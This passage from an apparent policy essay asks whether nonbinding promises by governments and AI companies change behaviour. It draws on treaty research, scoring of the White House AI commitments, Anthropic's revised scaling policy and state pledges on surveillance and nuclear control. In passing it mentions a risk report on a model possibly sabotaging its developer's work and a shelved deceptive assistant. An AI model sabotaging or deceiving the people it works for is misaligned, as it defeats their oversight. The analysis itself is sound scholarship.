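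Later research on courts fits Simmons's account. According to her 2012 article, Geoff Dancy and Kathryn Sikkink found that countries that had made specific treaty commitments prosecuted more officials for human rights abuses, and Sikkink and Hunjoon Kim had linked such prosecutions to better conduct. But both findings are correlations, and *Beth Simmons's realism*, a largely admiring review in *Humanity*, makes the same point about her book. Governments that are serious about human rights might ratify treaties, prosecute torturers and treat prisoners better for that same reason.

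Simmons's evidence concerns binding treaties, and most AI red lines aren't binding. She thinks the difference matters, partly because courts in some countries can enforce a treaty directly. But she acknowledges that other agreements can raise expectations in a similar way, and mentions the "Helsinki effect."

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 governments, including the Soviet Union and its allies, made a nonbinding promise to respect human rights. Soviet leaders mainly wanted the part that accepted Europe's postwar borders. But Soviet newspapers printed the whole text, and within a year dissidents in Moscow had formed a group to record violations. Similar groups followed, including Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia. Western diplomats raised dissidents' cases at the follow-up meetings scheduled in the Final Act.

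Governments jailed or exiled many of these activists, and the Moscow group disbanded in 1982, so the promise didn't protect the people who relied on it at the time. Its effect on the fall of communism is hard to separate from that of economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Still, it is probably the best example of a nonbinding and largely unenforced text that caused its signers more trouble than they expected. Regular review meetings contributed to this, and most AI declarations don't provide for them.

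### Choosing to sign and choosing to comply

Every study of this kind has to deal with the selection effect, in which countries sign because they already meant to comply. The most instructive dispute about this effect concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. The IMF doesn't directly reward countries for accepting or punish them for refusing.

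In data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signers restricted payments in about 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that hadn't signed. Simmons analyzed these data in a 2000 article and estimated that, after allowing for economic conditions and other measurable differences, signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. She argued that signing put a government's reputation at stake because investors would notice if it broke its word.

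von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, doubted that signing was the cause. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If doctors then compare the two groups, they can't tell the drug's effect from the differences that led people to choose it.

The timing in this case casts doubt on whether signing changed governments' behavior. The share of future signers with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions, so it largely recruited governments that already complied.

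Simmons had controlled for measurable influences, but a government's commitment to open markets is hard to measure. Von Stein built a model that jointly estimates which countries sign and which comply. If countries that were unexpectedly likely to sign were also unexpectedly likely to comply, the model attributes part of their compliance to unmeasured qualities they shared. With this correction, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, but the effect almost disappeared after that.

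Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen its members and restrain them. A government that expects to be embarrassed if it breaks a promise has reason to start complying before it signs. The treaty may therefore have caused some of the improvement that came before signing.

They also found a technical flaw in von Stein's model. One of its variables marked the years after a country had signed, so it predicted almost perfectly whether the country was a signer, and the model couldn't produce reliable estimates. They showed that most of the gap between the two results came from other choices, such as how each model allowed for the time since a country's last restrictions. When Simmons's original method handled time the way von Stein's did, the two methods gave almost the same answer.

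Simmons and Hopkins then tried a simpler approach. They paired 42 to 47 countries that signed with non-signers that had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and were similar in wealth, trade and other respects. In the year after signing, signers were about 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, with a wide margin of error, from about 4 points to 43. Like Simmons's first method, pairing can't rule out hidden differences between the countries.

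Together, the two articles suggest that signing had some effect, but that a good part of the difference between signers and non-signers existed beforehand. Estimates of the rest depend heavily on the method. The result is uncertain even with thirty years of data on more than a hundred countries. Only twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, so statistics alone won't settle the same question about AI.

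Article VIII was also easier to monitor than most AI promises, because IMF staff consulted governments every year and investors could find out about restrictions. Hathaway contrasted it with human rights treaties for this reason.

Even on von Stein's account, signing was useful to outsiders. A country usually had to remove its restrictions before the IMF would welcome it, so investors could infer from its signature that it had already done something difficult. AI declarations rarely have such a requirement.

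### The UN declaration on human cloning

The organizers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines also credit the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning with establishing "a crucial global norm" against cloning people. They list it as an example of governments agreeing on binding rules, but the declaration is nonbinding, and governments adopted it because they had failed to agree on a treaty.

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a UN treaty to ban reproductive cloning, which means creating a cloned baby. Hardly any government disagreed with that ban. But the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, which Britain, China and several other countries allowed or wanted to allow. After years of deadlock, the General Assembly settled for a declaration that calls on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are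 incompatible with human dignity."

The UN Declaration on Human Cloning passed in 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it. Opponents such as Britain said they would continue research cloning. Even supporters could disagree about what the declaration meant, because it called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", which could mean that every form is incompatible or that only some are.

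Research cloning continued. In 2013, scientists in Oregon produced stem cells from cloned human embryos, although the United States had voted for the declaration. However, nobody is known to have cloned a baby.

Several things besides the declaration's ban on reproductive cloning could explain that record. Many countries had already outlawed it, including Britain in 2001. Cloning is also dangerous and difficult. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy babies. A doctor who tried this with people would risk prison and many miscarriages, and would have few customers. To show that the declaration mattered, someone would need to find a government that passed a law, or a scientist who gave up a project, because of it.

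Negotiators of AI red lines may learn more from the failed treaty than from the declaration. Nearly all governments agreed on a narrow red line, but they lost the chance to make it binding because some held out for a wider one. Negotiators who agree that AI must not launch nuclear weapons could make the same mistake by tying that ban to a disputed limit on military AI in general.

### Where unenforced promises did better

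The human rights studies suggest that governments are more likely to keep a promise where people can sue, publish and organize. Many leading AI developers work in such countries. China also has capable developers, but it has no independent courts and few independent campaign groups.

Simmons found that the treaties she studied had the weakest effects in stable democracies and stable autocracies, the groups in which the United States and China are usually placed. She explained the weak effect in democracies by the fact that people there already had most of the rights in question. That explanation mostly does not apply to AI in the United States, because Americans do not yet have protection from most of the dangers that AI red lines cover, so they have both a motive and the means to make demands. Her explanation for autocracies, that protest is hopeless, applies to AI in China without much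 change.

Citizens also have to know when a broken promise affects them. A prisoner knows that the police have tortured him, and a woman may learn that her employer pays men more. But someone whose government secretly uses AI to rate its citizens may never find out. And when a developer breaks a limit on AI behavior, there may be no victim yet to bring a case.

Governments were also more likely to keep their promises when cheating gained them little. The United States could do without germ weapons because it had nuclear ones, and few people want to clone a baby. Soviet leaders thought secret germ weapons were worth having, and they violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. AI red lines differ widely in how much a violator would gain. Most companies could stop their chatbots from posing as humans without losing much. A limit on using AI to build better AI resembles the Biological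 Weapons Convention, because developers would have to give up what may be their largest advantage over rivals and because outsiders can't easily see the work.

Governments can decide who signs an AI agreement, though they can't do much about how tempting the technology is. They could copy the IMF by admitting a company only after it had passed an outside test or let evaluators examine its most capable internal model. Even without a penalty for later violations, a signature would at least show that the company had complied once.

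## Have AI developers kept the limits they signed?

Nobody tested whether the companies that signed the first large set of AI safety promises kept them. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to Joe Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included searching their models for dangers, protecting the models from theft and publicly reporting what the models could do. The White House set no penalties and assigned nobody to check compliance.

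### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insiders who might steal a model. They gave a company a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and they ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

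The average score was 52% (an earlier version of the paper gives 53%). OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The results varied even more from promise to promise:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
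| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Have their own staff search models for dangers | 7 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Search for every kind of danger the commitments list | 2 |
| Share non-public safety information with a government | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The paper is inconsistent about one of the eleven, Palantir, which gets full marks in a table. If the table is right, the average is 23%, still the lowest for any commitment.

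Some of the high scores are generous. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and audio, partly because those that don't make images or audio got the points automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal, because the White House had never defined what "protecting children" required.

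### Missing evidence and a missing baseline

A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about its security scores zero. This can be unfair, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and publishing details of their defenses could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The researchers still had good reasons to count silence as failure. The companies made their promises in public, partly to earn the public's trust, and each could raise its score by publishing more. For every security question, at least one company had published an answer. If the researchers had assumed that silent companies were keeping their promises, a company could have scored well by hiding everything. But like the Brennan Center's findings on the election pledge, the scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what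 they did.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments had changed what a company did. OpenAI had more than fifty outside experts look for dangers in GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it signed. Part of the researchers' search covered company actions back to the beginning of 2023, so companies could get credit for work they did before signing. Companies also have a commercial reason to report what their models can do.

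The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Researchers studying treaties could compare members with non-members, but most leading American developers signed these commitments, so there are few non-signers to compare them with. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to show what they changed because of it.

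### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The companies that signed at Seoul had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Outsiders can easily check whether they did. About ten of the original sixteen signers met the deadline, if we count an unfinished draft from xAI.

By the end of 2025, twenty companies had signed and twelve of them had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had published no limits of its own but had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments for binding ones.

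A company can also publish a framework that falls short of what it promised. The Midas Project (2025), an advocacy group, graded the sixteen original signers just after the deadline. It found that most, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the commitment. Meta and xAI had published documents by then, so the grades covered content as well as timing, and they partly reflect the group's own view of what a good framework should contain.

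A more detailed assessment that December, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored all twelve published frameworks and found a median of about 18%. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54%, so most companies could do far better without inventing new practices. The assessment also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A company with a vague framework is therefore harder to accuse of breaking its word than one with a precise framework.

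### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best framework for studying how a company treats its own limits, because Anthropic made a fairly precise promise and has published every revision. The original policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause a model's development and deployment if the model was about to reach a new level before the matching safeguards were ready.

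| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promises the pause, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Widens the exception; allows six months between rounds of testing instead of three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic builds models at the level below |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders |
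| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | State that Anthropic remains free to pause; let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, request outside reviews |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated AI research; requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a risk report |

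The escape clause was narrow at first. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic might have loosened its restrictions if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 broadened the clause to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to regulate in that case.

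Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area the tests weren't designed to establish the required safety margin. It judged that these shortfalls had posed minimal risk at most. It then doubled the interval between tests, explaining that a three-month deadline led to rushed work. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic still relaxed a limit after missing it. It tightened other parts of the policy, adding thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research and for AI that helps governments' weapons programs.

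The change in May 2025 came eight days before Anthropic first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, so the few employees capable of stealing the weights added little risk. Critics could reply that the company weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. But Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons rather than quietly reinterpreting its commitment.

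Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the best evidence that a published limit can change what a developer does. They include classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its policy. It also applied safeguards when it wasn't sure that a model had reached a threshold, though a company looking for an excuse could have used that uncertainty to do nothing. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.

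### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the promise to pause if the company could not keep risks at an acceptable level. Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. It said that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that it might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. One such safeguard is protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research organization RAND considers "currently not possible."

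Anthropic also thought the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could force an expensive pause. This is much like the biased report in the theory of cheap talk, except that the company would be reporting to itself.

Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked. Two weeks later, when it rewrote the policy, it replaced that threshold with a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, but it no longer promised the full argument for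 safety that crossing the old threshold would have required.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research group GovAI, disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favorably. They valued the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and thought it was better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. They also noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard. But they thought dropping the pause made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They added that Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation by its own reasoning.

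Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they lost less confidence than people who had considered the promise binding. They say Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and failed to correct it. This supports the charge of safety-washing more than the skeptics' view that everyone discounts an unenforced promise, because some people evidently believed this one, and they felt misled.

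In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached red lines. The reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic still got the highest grade of the nine companies, a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. The grades are partly opinions, but anyone can check how Anthropic's policy changed by comparing the old and new versions.

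### Limits that depend on competitors

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped the pause, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

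OpenAI's clause is stricter than the one Anthropic adopted in October 2024 because OpenAI can invoke it only after a rival has released a system. Anthropic could have acted on a prediction that a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI would still judge whether the rival's safeguards were comparable, but outsiders would know that OpenAI had lowered its own.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic changed its starting point. Previously it had promised strong safeguards and kept the right to weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Now it promises more modest ones and will strengthen them under certain conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out two situations in which the company must delay AI development as needed. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could do the work of all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress:

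- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

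These promises don't cover the situation that most worries supporters of red lines, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. They also don't apply if Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, which may usually be the case. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but that doesn't commit it to pausing.

If other developers copy Anthropic's policy, it matters whether they start with strong or weak safeguards. Suppose two evenly matched companies start with strong safeguards and may relax them only if the other does. Both can stay careful indefinitely, although one reckless newcomer, or a false rumor of one, could release them both from their promises. If they start with weak safeguards and promise to strengthen them only after the other has, each can wait for the other forever. Anthropic hopes to avoid this by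 setting an example and by keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. But for the most capable models, Anthropic has bound itself to move first only if it is clearly ahead.

### A delay that no promise required

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay training by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Dario Amodei called the decision proactive and said no safety incident had prompted it. Anthropic planned to use the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

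The delay is hard to explain if Anthropic's concern for safety was only for show. But it also weakens the case that published limits matter, because no rule required the company to hold back. Anthropic also suffered no obvious financial loss, since its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. The stock may have moved for other reasons, but investors evidently weren't alarmed. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on an AI safety forum, had described a much harsher scenario, in which Anthropic has a two-month lead, stops because its policy requires it to, and loses perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day. Under that pressure, it tries the cheapest fixes first.

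Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This comes closer to a red line stopping a product. But Amodei said the classifiers fell short of the standard "that we believe more capable models require," which sounds like a fresh judgment about new models. In its published policy, Anthropic promises only to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. Outsiders can't tell from his statement whether the policy alone would have stopped the release.

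### Cheap promises, costly promises and new safeguards

Much of the evidence fits the cynical view that companies keep easy promises and revise difficult ones. All sixteen White House signers described what their models could do and joined a forum, but only two showed that they had searched for every listed danger. Anthropic kept its policy while the safeguards were, by its own account, manageable, and dropped the promise to pause before reaching the levels where it expected the safeguards to be too burdensome to meet. It hadn't yet been forced to choose between pausing and falling behind, a situation it describes in the policy's introduction as likely but says "has not yet arisen."

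That summary is too simple, though. Helping citizens understand AI would cost a large company very little, yet none of the sixteen earned the point for it. Protecting model weights is expensive, but companies also have good reasons to keep their methods quiet, so the low scores may partly reflect secrecy. And by its own assessment, Anthropic has met at least one difficult goal that it was free to abandon. In February 2026, it aimed to become at least as good at finding ways around its own chemical and biological safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished in October.

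The more hopeful view rests mainly on the ASL-3 classifiers. They might not have been built without a written rule, which made a safety project a condition of launching a product. Managers who wanted the launch then had a reason to give the safety team what it needed. Anthropic hoped for this effect when it wrote the policy and says it occurred.

But Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway. A company whose model helped someone make a biological weapon would face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of its customers' trust. Other developers have introduced similar classifiers, either because they followed Anthropic's example or because they feared the same consequences. The main evidence for the policy's influence also comes from Anthropic, which wrote the policy. Its account is more believable than a press release because it also lists the policy's failures. For example, Anthropic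 had hoped its thresholds would create agreement about risks, and they did not.

There is modest evidence that publishing a limit can lead a company to introduce a safeguard sooner or improve it when doing so is only moderately burdensome. There is no comparable evidence that companies will keep such limits when that means giving up the lead. Four leading developers have already weakened or dropped the pledges that would have required them to stop.

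### Evidence that could settle the question

The most persuasive evidence would be a developer giving up a major release solely because of a limit it had already published. The product would have to be ready and likely to sell, and competitors would have to be close enough to benefit. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't meet this test because customers wouldn't have wanted a deceptive assistant. Anthropic's six-week delay doesn't either, because the company only postponed the model.

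If internal records showed that Claude Opus 4 was ready to launch in early 2025 and Anthropic held it back until its classifiers were ready, the policy would deserve a good deal of credit. It would deserve less if the classifiers were finished first, or if executives had planned them before anyone wrote the policy. Researchers could also compare when, if ever, signers with and without published frameworks introduced safeguards against biological weapons. They would have to account for the companies without frameworks mostly having less capable models.

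Evidence could also establish that a developer had broken its commitments. A leaked memo might show that executives redefined a threshold because a profitable model was about to cross it, or a company might release a model after finding in its own tests that the model exceeded the limit.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. The outside evaluators now working inside the company could examine one of those decisions. They would need to see what the published policy required at the time, what the company expected to lose by delaying, and whether anyone making the decision cited the policy as the reason.

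## Have states kept the AI limits they declared?

It is harder to judge whether governments have kept their commitments than whether a company like Anthropic has, because Anthropic publishes each revision of its safety policy. Governments rarely revise their AI declarations, and they keep secret much of the conduct that would show whether they comply.

A government violates a limit when it does what the text plainly forbids. It narrows the limit when it keeps the words but interprets them to allow what it wants to do. Compliance is untested if there is no known breach and either outsiders couldn't have detected one or the government never had much reason to commit one.

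### Surveillance and social scoring since 2021

All the governments below belonged to UNESCO in November 2021, when its members rejected the use of AI for mass surveillance and social scoring.

| Country | Practice since then | Official defense | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Police announced in 2023 that they would use cameras to identify women without headscarves and send them warnings | Enforcing the dress law and public order | Violation |
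| Russia | Police used face recognition in the Moscow metro in 2022 to stop people they expected to protest | Public safety and catching wanted people | Violation |
| China | Police used phone data and face recognition to trace people who had protested against Covid lockdowns in late 2022 | People must exercise their rights within the law | Violation |
| Britain | Police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024 | Software checks faces against a watchlist and deletes the rest at once | Narrowing |
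| France | The family benefits agency scored households on how likely they were to have been overpaid | The scores help staff find errors, and staff carry out the checks | Narrowing |

The officials who defend these systems usually describe their work as, for example, policing or accounting, rather than arguing that mass surveillance or social scoring is acceptable.

British police vans and Moscow's metro cameras both scan every passing face and compare it with a list. But the vans stay in one place for a few hours, and the police announce their presence. Moscow's cameras are permanent, and police have used them against people who had committed no crime. Calling Moscow's practice a violation of the limit and Britain's a narrowing of it is a judgment about purpose and scale, and UNESCO's members addressed neither in the text.

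The ban on social scoring is just as hard to apply. China's social credit system consists mostly of blacklists, for example of people who ignore court judgments, along with records on companies and some local experiments with points. The government does not give every citizen a single score, though many people outside China believe it does. Little of the system needs AI.

A better example of abuse comes from Zhengzhou. In June 2022, officials there turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 people red, which restricted their movements, because many of them were bank customers who planned to protest over frozen savings. The local authorities later punished five officials under China's own rules on health codes, so the punishment isn't evidence that the UNESCO text had any influence.

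The French benefits agency gave higher risk scores to households with a low income or an unemployed member. Fifteen organizations challenged the system in court in 2024. A family with a high score was more likely to face an intrusive inspection, partly because it was poor. This is close to what many people fear from social scoring, although the system's defenders can fairly say that the score concerned overpayments and not a person's general worth.

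Some of these systems were already running when UNESCO's members adopted the text, so it didn't cause the violations. It also didn't stop Iran from starting a new campaign afterward.

### The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House, as quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). China's official account included the same commitment. The two presidents also stressed that their countries should be prudent in developing military AI, but did not rule out any other use of it.

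Two months before its agreement with Biden, China declined to sign a summit document in Seoul with a similar principle on nuclear weapons, as AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. Since China doesn't endorse every text of this kind, its agreement with Biden is a little more informative, although the Seoul document also covered other military uses of AI that China may have disliked. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) judged the 2024 statement helpful because it reduced concern that major nuclear powers might automate the decision to launch.

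The promise covers the decision itself but almost none of the steps leading up to it. Software can still sort satellite data, estimate whether an attack is under way and rank the possible responses. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems to process more information faster. The association, a nonproliferation group in Washington, warns that commanders under pressure may receive lists of options written by an algorithm.

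Suppose early-warning software reports that missiles are probably incoming and offers a president three options, each a nuclear strike. The president has perhaps ten minutes to decide and picks one. A human made the decision, so both governments could say they had kept the promise. But the software shaped what the president believed and determined which options were listed, and it may have left out waiting.

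Outsiders can't check whether states keep even the narrow version of the limit. Arms inspectors can count missiles and measure silos, but no government will let a rival read the software in its nuclear command system, because the rival might learn how to disable it. A programmer could change the software the day after an inspection. If a military automated a launch decision, the change might have no visible effect until a crisis.

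The United States reaffirmed the principle at home in December 2024, when Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The United States and China have been less explicit with each other since then. In Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration repeating an older promise that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) quotes the two sentences on nuclear war and nuclear risks, and neither mentions AI.

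That older promise has a discouraging history. Reagan and Gorbachev made it in 1985, and the leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it on January 3, 2022. Fifty-two days later, Croucher notes, Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. Putin said after the Shenzhen summit that nobody would be forced to comply with the new declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

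The Biden–Xi promise is a case of untested compliance. Neither government is known to have broken it or to have wanted to.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in autumn 2026

Trump and Xi met twice that autumn. In September, besides the channel for AI incidents, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported. The channel reminded some people of the Cold War "red telephone," but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what either side would have to tell the other. According to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said the two presidents had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

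These are promises to communicate, and both governments benefit from keeping them. They don't forbid anything.

The November meeting in Shenzhen may have gone further, but the evidence comes almost entirely from one side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to AsiaOne. A nuclear strike would be a major operation, so an agreement in those terms would include the 2024 promise and extend it to major conventional attacks.

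In China's official account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control." Xi's statement is broader than Bessent's version because it also applies to civilian AI, but it is much less definite, and Xinhua doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. Trump said only that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI.

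In 2024 both governments published the same commitment, so each could quote the other's words. If China launched an autonomous attack next year in breach of the Shenzhen understanding, American diplomats could cite only their own treasury secretary's recollection of what was agreed. That understanding is also untested, and until both governments publish it, nobody can say exactly what would count as breaking it.

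### American policy and the Political Declaration

The United States wrote the best-known set of promises on military AI, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and launched it in 2023. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It is nonbinding and bans no weapon. Governments that endorse it agree to review new systems for legality, test them rigorously, be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways, and put senior officials in charge of the most consequential ones.

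American officials had already weakened the text before most of those countries joined. The first version, from February 2023, called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear weapons. "Informing" would have covered the early-warning software that the Biden–Xi statement leaves out. The final version, published that November, omitted this clause. The officials revised the text openly rather than quietly reinterpreting it, but they removed the promise that would have constrained nuclear powers the most.

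Since then, American policy has moved toward fewer restrictions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing to cut its staff by about half. In January 2026 he told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. A month later, the United States declined to sign a statement on military AI at a summit in Spain, although it had endorsed the texts from two earlier summits in the series.

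None of these steps clearly breaks the Political Declaration. A smaller office can still test weapons rigorously, and senior officials can still oversee a lawful use. But the Pentagon publishes too little about its reviews for outsiders to tell whether either is happening. American compliance is unverified, and there is less reason to be confident of it than there was in 2023.

### The Geneva talks and "meaningful human control"

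Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, more than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. But all 128 parties must agree to any decision. Russia objected through an all-night session, and the conference settled for a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not carry legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account.

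News agencies described this outcome differently. The Associated Press reported that efforts to establish rules had stalled, while AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) emphasized the progress toward a pact. Both descriptions are accurate, because governments now have a mandate to draft rules but have put off the hardest question, and any one of them can still block agreement on it. AFP adds that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, are reluctant to accept binding rules. No party to these talks has yet accepted a limit that it could break.

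Drafters who need everyone's consent have good reason to choose words everyone can accept. Campaigners have promoted "meaningful human control" since 2013, and many governments like the phrase, partly because they can interpret it in different ways.

Suppose an officer marks a square on a map, five kilometers on each side, and sends in a drone with orders to destroy any tank it finds there in the next two hours. The drone finds a tank and fires with nobody watching. One government could say that a human was in control because the officer chose the area, the time and the kind of target. Another could insist that a person approve each strike. A third might accept the strike as long as the officer could have called the drone back.

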